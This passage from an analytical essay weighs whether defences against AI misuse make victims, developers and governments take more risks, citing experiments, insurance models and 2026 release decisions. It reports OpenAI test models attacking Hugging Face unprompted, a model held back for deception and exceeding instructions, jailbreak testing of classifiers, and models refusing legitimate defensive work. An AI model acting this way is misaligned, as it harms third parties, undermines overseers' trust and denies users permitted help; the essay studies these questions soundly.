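This differs slightly from moral hazard because nobody has offered to cover the reader's loss. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "perfectly rational", because a headline without a warning may have passed a check. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, readers could tell that an unstamped headline had not been checked, and the effect disappeared and slightly reversed.

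Labelling some images as AI-generated seems to have a similar side effect, because people then believe unlabelled images slightly more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real and six AI-generated images, and labelled half of the AI images for two of the three groups. A label lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Most of that rise may be harmless, because it was clear for real photographs, which deserved more belief, but small and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

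*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) varied the truth of the claim separately from the origin of the image, which revealed a more worrying result. Its 1,354 participants judged 24 social media posts. When labels were present, people were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they believed more false claims with ordinary photographs and fewer true claims with AI images. Overall, they became a little worse at telling true from false. The participants seem to have treated the AI label as a judgment on whether the claim was true, though it only indicates how the image was made.

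Other studies found no change in vigilance. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels on some headlines did not affect how people responded to unlabelled ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which is more representative than the volunteers in most of this research. An AI label on a news article about universal basic income lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but did not change people's general concern about online misinformation. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment with 1,601 Americans, found that messages about public policy were just as persuasive with an AI label. That result casts more doubt on the benefit of labels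 than on their safety, because readers who ignore a label gain no protection from it.

Together, these experiments suggest that partial labelling makes some people trust unlabelled content slightly more. They are weaker evidence about fraud, because the participants had no money at stake. A finance clerk deciding whether to pay an invoice has more reason to be careful than someone rating headlines for a survey.

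If that clerk stops checking calls and relies on a detection tool, they are worse off only if the tool catches fewer fraudulent calls than their own checks did. Suppose fraudsters make 100 calls in cloned voices, and the clerk catches half of them by ringing back on a known number. A tool that flags 80 of the calls helps even if the clerk stops ringing back, because only 20 get through instead of 50. If it flags only 40, then 60 get through. Fraudsters can test cloned voices against the tool, so a tool that used to catch enough calls may stop doing so.

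### Insured organisations

Cyber insurance covers an organisation's losses from attacks on its computers. Being insured can make the organisation a more rewarding target for ransom demands, and may also make it careless. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023), a theoretical work, explains that an insurer can look at what a customer spends on security before selling the policy, but cannot tell from this what the customer will do once insured.

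Insurers' requirements encourage firms to take more care. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* accepts that insured firms may neglect security, and describes how insurers respond by tying premiums to a firm's security and refusing claims from firms that failed to take reasonable steps to maintain it. In theory, if insurers could observe security perfectly, insured firms would spend more on it to earn lower premiums. *Optimal Cyber-Insurance Contract Design for Dynamic Risk Management and Mitigation* (2018) summarises other models in which insurance improves the security of a whole network. In one of them, a monopoly insurer can have no expected profit, which would give it little reason to stay in the market.

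Real insurers observe their clients far from perfectly. They can check that a company keeps backups more easily than they can know whether a tired employee will click on a link. The models show that insurance could increase or reduce security spending, but not which has happened. As with ransom payments, comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would be misleading. A better test would follow the same companies before and after their insurer tightened its conditions. Without such data, it is hard to say whether insurance has made organisations more careless or more careful.

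Public compensation has a further problem, because a government that charges potential victims no premium cannot reward their precautions with a discount. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes among the possible remedies for attacks on critical infrastructure. The risk that such a scheme discourages precautions depends on who receives the money. If it pays a water company's repair bills whatever the state of its security, the company is in the same position as a firm with full insurance at a fixed premium. Paying the households that lost their water is much safer, because they cannot protect the pumps and so have no precautions to drop.

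### Keeping potential victims careful

Compensation is most likely to cause carelessness when it goes to whoever could have prevented the loss. Even then, it rarely covers the whole loss. Opioid users told interviewers that they were still careful when naloxone was available because it brings on withdrawal. Fraud victims who get their money back have still lost time and sleep. A clinic's insurer can pay for new computers but cannot make stolen medical records private again.

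Detection tools could also make people less careful, because they may assume that anything the tools don't flag is safe. The "TRUE" stamps suggest that marking what has passed a check, as well as what has failed, could partly solve this. For instance, a phone could mark calls from a verified bank number, so that an unmarked call would seem unchecked rather than safe.

Safer defaults are less likely to make people careless. Automatic updates and a one-day delay on large payments to new recipients protect people even when they aren't paying attention. These measures are also easy to overlook, and people seldom change their behavior in response to protection they don't notice. Redundancy, such as a spare pumping station, is also fairly unlikely to make the operator careless when it mainly protects the public, because the operator still has to pay to repair the damaged station. If it also spared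 the operator most of the cost of an attack, the operator could take less care over security.

The standard remedy in insurance is a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays. In the earlier example of the company with a fixed premium, the £60,000 training lowers the chance of a loss by 10 percentage points, so the deductible would have to exceed £600,000 before the company would buy the training. That would leave the company with most of the loss it wanted to insure. The insurer could instead make training a condition of cover. If the premium equalled the expected loss, the company would pay £100,000 for insurance and £60,000 for training. The total of £160,000 is less than the £200,000 it would expect to lose with neither.

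Conditional cover works less well when firms expose one another. In the two-firm example, an insurer that covers only A and suspects that B is unprotected would lower A's premium by just 180 for security that costs 185. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering both firms could require both to invest and lower each premium by 200. A legal minimum standard would have the same effect, and with these numbers a fine of slightly more than 5 would enforce it. Regulators might not need to reach every firm. Brookings, describing the same theory, notes that one company in a strategic position may lead all the others to follow. A large cloud provider might be such a company.

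These conditions suit organisations better than individuals. A hospital can plan its security and prove that it kept backups. A pensioner who hears what sounds like her grandson begging for money has to decide within minutes, while frightened. A rule that refused refunds to anyone who failed to ring back would exclude many of the people who are easiest to deceive. For individuals, a small deductible and a bank that delays suspicious payments would leave some reason to be careful without letting one mistake ruin them.

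## Whether developers release more when society is better defended

Developers decide which AI models to build and make available, and attackers and potential victims can respond only to those. A company that sees hospitals and banks becoming harder to attack might release a model it would otherwise have held back, or publish the weights of one it would have kept on its own servers. Adaptation would then increase diffusion, which its definition treats as fixed. The studies of needle exchange and naloxone offer little guidance here because they measured the behavior of drug users, not suppliers.

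### Heroin dealers, cigarette makers and AI companies

Heroin dealers have little reason to adjust to a needle exchange. If safer injecting attracts a few more customers, dealers will serve them, but studies that count drug use or overdoses already capture that effect. A dealer is unlikely to hold back a stronger product until enough customers have clean needles. An AI company, however, could hold back a more capable model until society is better defended. Its release decisions include whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a model available.

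The closest case in drug policy is tobacco, a legal drug with a few large suppliers. As evidence mounted that smoking causes cancer, cigarette companies brought out "light" and low-tar brands. Machines measured the tar for their ratings by taking puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and many of the new cigarettes had tiny filter holes that let in air and diluted the smoke. But smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so they took bigger puffs, smoked more cigarettes or covered the holes with their fingers, and took in much more tar than the ratings suggested. The US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

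In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that tobacco companies had tried to keep worried smokers as customers by marketing light cigarettes as an alternative to quitting, while knowing that the health benefit was doubtful at best. Nobody who runs a needle exchange profits from heroin, so the drug studies didn't have to account for a supplier that could use safety as a selling point.

An AI company could do something similar by citing society's defences as a reason to buy, or to permit, a risky model. But the cigarette companies designed the supposed protection themselves, it barely worked, and smokers bore most of the harm. People outside the AI companies carry out most adaptation to AI, and much of it works. The cigarette case is therefore good evidence that suppliers in a concentrated industry may exploit people's belief that they are protected, but weaker evidence about how suppliers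 respond to real protection.

### What a developer stands to lose

How much a developer responds to better defences depends on λ, the share of the harm it bears. Legal liability is one of several parts of λ. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of users, but victims of an AI-assisted hack would usually have a harder case. They would have to show that a particular model helped the attacker, and the company could reply that the attacker was to blame.

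Liability also has an upper limit. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have no financial reason to care about the part they cannot pay for. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $5 trillion, and a $1 billion precaution would lower its probability from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion. But a developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would not take it.

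Shavell showed that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, a developer that skips it faces an expected loss of 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it spends the $1 billion on the precaution. A start-up worth $20 billion would face an expected loss of only $0.2 billion, so it would skip the precaution under either rule.

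The limit on liability also affects how a developer responds to adaptation. If better emergency planning halves the cost of the disaster to $2.5 trillion, the developer still stands to lose its entire $500 billion, so it has no new reason to take risks. But if better defences halve the *probability* of the disaster, they also halve the developer's expected liability. For the very worst disasters, measures that limit the damage therefore weaken the deterrent effect of liability less than measures that prevent the disaster.

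Concern for reputation restrains developers when people can trace the harm to them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks and delayed its next release. A company is much less likely to suffer for a phishing message that nobody can link to its model. Fear of regulation also restrains developers, but only partly, because new rules after a disaster would burden the whole industry, not just the company at fault.

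Staff can also restrain a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but a company short of skilled researchers would plausibly listen to them.

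In the earlier model, an actor that bears none of the harm already does as much as it wants, so protection does not lead it to do more. Developers are roughly in this position with everyday capabilities. For example, companies have already released models that can write emails, so a better spam filter will not cause them to release one.

Developers do hold back the most dangerous capabilities. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered its strongest hacking AI to only about 200 organisations, although its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools for defence. In the model, a small improvement in protection backfires if fear of harm was keeping activity below half its unrestrained level, and access this narrow is probably far below half. Moral hazard among developers is therefore most worrying for the capabilities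 they now withhold.

A higher λ also means less risk to begin with, so it does not follow that developers should bear less of the harm. Even a developer that weighed harm to others equally with its own profits would release more when society became safer, but only where the gain exceeded the added harm.

### When a rival would release anyway

Competition can weaken a developer's reasons for restraint. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer that holds back loses sales and prevents little harm, since attackers will use the rival's model. A developer in that position will probably release its model however well society is defended, so better defences have little effect on its decision.

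Protection is more likely to cause trouble when fear of a disaster is holding both rivals back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models races for powerful and risky technologies. In these models, competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks to get ahead.

An invented example, simpler than their models, shows how this can happen. Two developers compete for a market worth 100. Each can rush its model out or wait until it is safe. If only one rushes, it takes the whole market. Otherwise, they split it. Each rushed release has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost *each* company 400 through lawsuits, lost trust and new regulation, so the expected cost to each company is 60 per rushed release. If better defences lower the chance of a disaster to 10 percent, the expected cost falls to 40. The table shows each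 developer's expected gain.

| Chance of disaster per rushed release | Both wait | Only one rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50 each | 40 for the one that rushes, −60 for the other | −70 each |
| 10% | 50 each | 60 for the one that rushes, −40 for the other | −30 each |

Each developer does better by waiting if a rushed release has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, and by rushing if the chance is 10 percent, whatever the other developer does. Lowering the risk to 10 percent therefore leads both to rush, which raises the chance of at least one disaster from zero to 19 percent. The developers are also worse off, since each expects to lose 30 instead of gaining 50.

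The protection backfires here because the developers are competing. A developer with no rival would keep the whole market if it waited, so if the delay cost it only 10, it would wait at either level of risk. Two rivals could also both wait if each were sure that the other would, but neither can easily check. The result also depends on how much the protection lowers the risk. If it had lowered the chance of disaster only from 15 to 13 percent, the expected cost would have been 52, and both would still have waited.

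Real developers seem to be somewhere between these cases. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match its restricted model within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Epoch AI notes an argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already caught up, performing as well on a range of hacking tests, and that its release led to no catastrophe. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that by October Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own at exploiting security flaws. Restraint by one company therefore gives defenders months rather than years, and the benefit depends on how they use that time.

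### Why developers held models back in 2026

Several developers restricted or delayed models in 2026, and the reasons they gave are the best available evidence of whether society's defences affect release decisions.

In April, Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

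Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders, through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, as could more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". But the condition for releasing such models widely was a change in the model itself, since Anthropic would first need safeguards that could detect and block its most dangerous outputs.

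Six weeks later, defenders were far from ready. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed only 75. Anthropic thought this count probably left out some fixes, and it expected more soon because the maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws. But it described the system as overloaded, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The update says no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards to release such a model.

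On 2 June Anthropic repeated that it had not yet developed those safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and told its customers that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic offered to its existing partners. Anthropic says that separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

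Anthropic had presumably been working on the safeguards for months, so both June statements may have been true when it made them. But a week gave outsiders little time to check. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the public release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2026) reports that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing suggests that money drove the decision but does not establish it. On the other hand, Dario Amodei said in October that Anthropic had had these models since February and, by delaying their release, had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

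Other observers doubted Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a commenter who suspected it was too expensive to run, and mentions others who wondered whether the warnings were marketing. These are guesses by people on internet forums, but a company can have several reasons for a delay and announce only the most flattering one.

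OpenAI made a similar choice in September with its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave full access to those abilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. Forlini reports that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident the model could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Defenders' needs mattered, but the test was again how the model behaved rather than how well defended its potential targets were.

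Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Ray says the release was scrapped, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says it was delayed. The concern was what the model might do on its own, which stronger defences at banks or hospitals would have addressed at most partly. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety, so fear of regulation may also have influenced it.

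In November Anthropic announced more delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson reports that the six-week delay was to a model's release, but Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it was to training. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) specifies that the first stage of training moved from November to January. Most likely, Anthropic made several separate decisions and Johnson conflated two of them. Amodei also hoped that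 the example would push competitors towards similar restraint.

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on classifiers, because it planned to publish its model's weights and a company cannot run classifiers on copies that other people have downloaded. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still much better at hacking.

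The table sorts these decisions by the reasons the companies gave.

| Decision in 2026 | The model and its safeguards | Defenders' readiness | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | Main reason: no adequate safeguards | Reason for giving defenders early access | Expected to catch up, so defenders had to hurry |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 (June) | Main reason: new classifiers | Not a condition | Not a stated reason |
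| OpenAI limits Astra's hacking abilities (September) | Main reason: risk of misuse | Reason for giving defenders early access | Not a stated reason |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Main reason: deception and exceeding instructions | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
| Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data (October) | Main reason: risk of misuse | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
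| Anthropic delays releases and training (November) | Main reason: weak classifiers and controls | Not a stated reason | Hoped that they would follow |

In every case the main reason for releasing more was the model or its safeguards. None of the companies said it was releasing more because society had become better defended. Fable 5 is the most informative case, because less than three weeks before its release Anthropic had published figures showing that maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws it had reported to them. If Anthropic had been waiting for defenders to catch up, it would probably have waited longer. This suggests faster repairs would not have brought the release forward by much, which counts against strong moral hazard in this case.

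These six decisions by three companies are weak evidence about developers in general, because the sample is small and most of them are decisions to hold something back. A company that quietly dropped a planned restriction because its customers had good security would have nothing to announce, so the list would miss that kind of moral hazard. The head start may also have made Anthropic more comfortable about releasing Fable 5, even though the company did not mention this. Nobody can observe what the same company would have done if defences had been worse.

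A better test would compare areas where defences improve at different speeds. Suppose governments introduced strict screening of synthetic DNA orders while software security stayed the same. If developers then relaxed their restrictions on biology but not on hacking, they would probably be responding to the screening. Internal records of release meetings would also help, particularly if they predated the public announcement.

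Anthropic released Fable 5 once it believed that its own classifiers worked, which is one clear response to protection among the 2026 decisions. The classifiers change what users can get from the model, so they are not societal adaptation. But developers could come to treat society's defences the same way, as another condition to meet before release. Whether that would be bad depends on whether the defences work.

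### When wider release is a benefit

A defender of adaptation can accept that developers will release more and reply that this is partly the aim. Bernardi and colleagues consider more open release a benefit of adaptation because they expect open models to encourage innovation, spread decision-making power and let outside researchers examine how the models work.

Examples of restrictions hindering legitimate work are easy to find. When Fable 5 came out, it passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones from researchers, to a weaker model. Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they were too cautious and refused. According to Forlini, Hugging Face said it had to turn to an open Chinese model instead.

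The earlier model of one decision includes the gain to the actor and the harm to everyone else, but omits the benefit to users, who often get much more value from an AI model than they pay for it. Extra releases could therefore be good for society even if total harm rose somewhat.

The reply works only if the protection is real and the developer judges it correctly. A company that overestimates society's defences will release too much, and people outside it may suffer first. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can correct the mistake. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government ordered it to, and later restored access. Nobody could do the same with a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

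*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that open weights come with "no undo button". People can copy them indefinitely, remove their safeguards at little cost and ignore the licence. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so the least cautious developer may decide what everyone has to defend against.

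Being able to withdraw a model can greatly reduce the expected harm from releasing it. Suppose new defences have an 80 percent chance of preventing all harm from a model and a 20 percent chance of failing, which would lead to 10 units of harm a month. If the model is on the company's servers, the company notices the failure and withdraws the model after two months, so expected harm is 20 percent of 20 units, or 4. If the weights are public, attackers keep using the model until society builds better defences, say two years later, so expected harm is 20 percent of 240 units, or 48. Publishing the weights at once makes sense only if it brings at least 44 units more benefit than access through the company.

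The company could instead offer the model on its servers for two months and publish the weights only if the defences hold. In this example that would keep the expected harm at 4, and the public would wait two months for the benefits of openness. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for a similar reason, to give society time to adapt. But this trial would test outside defences less severely than open release would, because the company's classifiers stop many attacks while the model is on its servers, and anyone could remove the safeguards once the weights are published. A fairer trial would let trusted testers use an unrestricted version to attack realistic copies of banks' and hospitals' systems.

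Moonshot's approach reduces the danger in the model itself. Bernardi and colleagues note that some changes, such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, are harder to reverse than training it to refuse requests. Filtering the training data is probably also harder to reverse. However, a skilled group could train the missing knowledge back in, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept most of its hacking ability.

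Publishing a model is also irreversible only to a degree, because the model becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find, and in two years it may seem feeble. This is less reassuring when the targets are hard to repair. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed to hundreds of millions of devices with built-in software that nobody can easily update. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a single successful attack might do irreversible harm before defences improved.

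### Developers that pay for or sell defences

AI companies help to build society's defences as well as reacting to them. Besides Project Glasswing, Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. OpenAI's products include GPT-6 Cyber, which finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes for them, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed a total of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks that AI creates.

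Much of this is probably useful, and developers are well placed to do it because they know what their models can do before anyone else and can give defenders access first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this early access. Paying for defences also makes developers bear part of the cost of the risks they create, but money a company has already donated does not make its next risky release more expensive.

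Selling defences affects a developer's incentives in two opposing ways. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. If a wave of attacks does 10 units of damage to a company's reputation but brings in 4 units of revenue from worried customers, the company's net loss is only 6. In the model's terms, the sales lower the company's λ, so it has less reason to prevent the attacks. But a company that charges defenders for the best hacking model also has a commercial reason not to publish the weights, since that would give the model to attackers and competitors. No public evidence shows which effect is stronger.

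Developers may also judge their own work too favorably. The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI when it made its commitment, so its wealth depends heavily on the success of the company whose risks it hopes to reduce. Even if its work is excellent, it may be the wrong body to decide whether society is ready for OpenAI's next model. Cigarette companies had a similar conflict of interest when they advertised tar ratings they knew were misleading.

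Anthropic has so far been more open than the cigarette companies were, because it published the unflattering number of repairs itself. But nothing obliges it to keep doing so. Defenders look well prepared if judged by the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found, but badly behind if judged by the 75 repairs to open-source software. A developer that wants to cite better defences as a reason for release should have to show how many flaws users have actually closed, and let someone with no stake in the release check the figure.

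## Whether adaptation weakens the case for restricting AI

A developer can cite society's defences as a reason to release a model, and a government can cite them as a reason to allow it. If voters hear that banks and hospitals are now hard to attack, they may see less need for limits on what companies build or publish. The drug studies are little help in judging whether this happens, because they did not measure whether legislators spent less on treatment after harm reduction was introduced, but climate researchers have studied a much closer case.

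### The same worry about climate engineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would mask some of the warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. Critics fear that even discussing it will weaken support for cutting emissions. Wagner and Merk (2019) suggest in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* that this fear may be the main reason research on the subject was taboo for so long.

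Lin's *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* argues that geoengineering probably would undermine mainstream climate policy. Lin compares geoengineering research to an insurance policy, with the government as the insurer and the public as the insured. But an insurance company pays for its customers' fires, whereas a society that cools its climate pays for the cooling itself and lives with any remaining damage. Wagner and Zizzamia's *Green Moral Hazards* (2021) suggests that "moral hazard" may be a misnomer here because often no higher authority shields people from the consequences. Wagner and Merk call the effect a version of crowding out, and *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, by Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, proposes the replacement term in its title.

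The term "moral hazard" suggests that someone has done wrong without showing what the wrong is. The philosopher Benjamin Hale set out 15 versions of the moral hazard worry about geoengineering in a talk, *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering* (2010), and later wrote a chapter on the same subject, *The World that Would Have Been* (2012). In one version, geoengineering lets people keep burning fossil fuels. In others, it lets one country rely on another to solve the problem, or gives politicians an excuse to avoid discussing other measures. Hale argues that each version needs a separate moral argument. For example, if geoengineering removed the harm from burning fossil fuels, a critic would have to explain what was still wrong with burning them.

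Adaptation can weaken support for restricting AI without doing any harm. Suppose a government drops a licensing rule for voice-cloning tools because banks can now detect nearly every cloned voice. If the rule was there only to prevent fraud, nothing has gone wrong. In *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, Reynolds (2014) argues on economic grounds that when two policies are substitutes, doing less of one because the other works can benefit everyone. He adds that climate engineering could in theory even increase emissions cuts, because a society that suffers less damage is better off and may spend some of the gain on further protection (an income effect).

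Reynolds concludes that if the goal is to minimise climate risks, the worry that climate engineering will displace emissions cuts is no reason to restrict research on it. A similar conclusion is reasonable for research on AI defences. But substituting defences for restrictions becomes a mistake if officials overestimate the defences, or if the people left exposed have no say. It is also riskier when it leads to the release of open weights, which no government can recall.

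### Experiments on public support

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran one of the most careful tests of the climate worry in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. They advertised a study of current topics, so that participants would not know it was about climate, and analysed the responses of 2,284 Americans. Everyone read a short text on abortion, one on gene editing, and a third that differed by group. The third text was about solar geoengineering for one group, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for another, and racism for the last. They included the emissions text because any reminder of climate change might affect people's answers, even one that did not mention geoengineering.

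Participants earned money by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to climate charities. They could also click on links to climate petitions, and they reported their support for a carbon tax and their intentions to cut emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect. The sample was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect that explained only about 1 percent of the variation in responses, and further tests counted against any effect large enough to matter. However, the sums were less than a pound, and reading one paragraph is not much like following a public debate for years.

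Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found that Americans who learned about geoengineering became more likely to support a national carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo review a German study that also found greater willingness to pay for emissions cuts, a British one that found no effect on willingness to pay taxes, and an American one that found less support for cuts. The size of the drop in the American study depended on how the researchers described geoengineering. In the largest experiment, Merk and Wagner tested messages about climate engineering on about 340,000 Facebook users. The messages mostly did not change people's willingness to support a large environmental charity.

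These results suggest that the average effect on the public is small and could be in either direction. The increases may have occurred because a plan to spray chemicals into the sky sounds alarming and makes climate change seem more serious. Better backups and faster software updates are unlikely to alarm anyone, so learning about them might reassure people instead. The experiments did not test sea walls, which would be a closer parallel to these measures than geoengineering.

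Voters are also only part of the political channel. A company that wants to avoid a licensing rule can pay lobbyists to tell officials that society is ready, and an official who depends on that company for advice may believe them. In one experiment from the same review, a game about a climate disaster, participants playing citizens showed no moral hazard, but those playing policymakers somewhat expected citizens to show it. Real officials who share that expectation might keep quiet about adaptation or underfund it because they fear a reaction that may not happen.

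Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on AI, though it would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one group about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, tell another about the same attacks and about defences that work, and give a third an unrelated text. They could then measure support for licensing or for limits on open weights, and offer participants the chance to sign a real petition. Running the same test on legislative staff would be harder but more useful.

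### Three views of what restriction is for

If adaptation weakens restrictions on AI, how much that matters depends partly on what the restrictions can achieve. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of relying on nonproliferation, or trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and its core techniques are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for longer, governments would have to restrict open weights and ordinary paid access, and tighten those controls as computing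 got cheaper.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that indefinite nonproliferation would be invasive and ineffective. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any given time and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. A fixed capability is harder to control because the cost of matching it keeps falling. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

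Toner nevertheless supports a limited delay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments might use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies rework their security. Delaying a capability's spread lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting it before it appears. Toner warns that the buffer could still be too short if AI advances very fast, and she doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

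In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as they do with materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, they think AI chips can play much the same role that uranium did. Toner takes them to be proposing indefinite controls, and argues that chip controls can't stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement.

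An invented example shows where these views differ. Suppose a new hacking ability does 10 units of harm a month from when attackers get it until defenders finish their repairs. Each month of restriction keeps the ability from attackers but also deprives legitimate users of 3 units of benefit. The table gives the total of the harm and the lost benefits.

| | No delay | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
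|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs take 12 months and start only when attackers get the ability | 120 | 138 | 156 | 174 |
| Repairs take 12 months and start when the ability first appears | 120 | 78 | 36 | 54 |
| Repairs take 4 months and start when the ability first appears | 40 | 18 | 36 | 54 |

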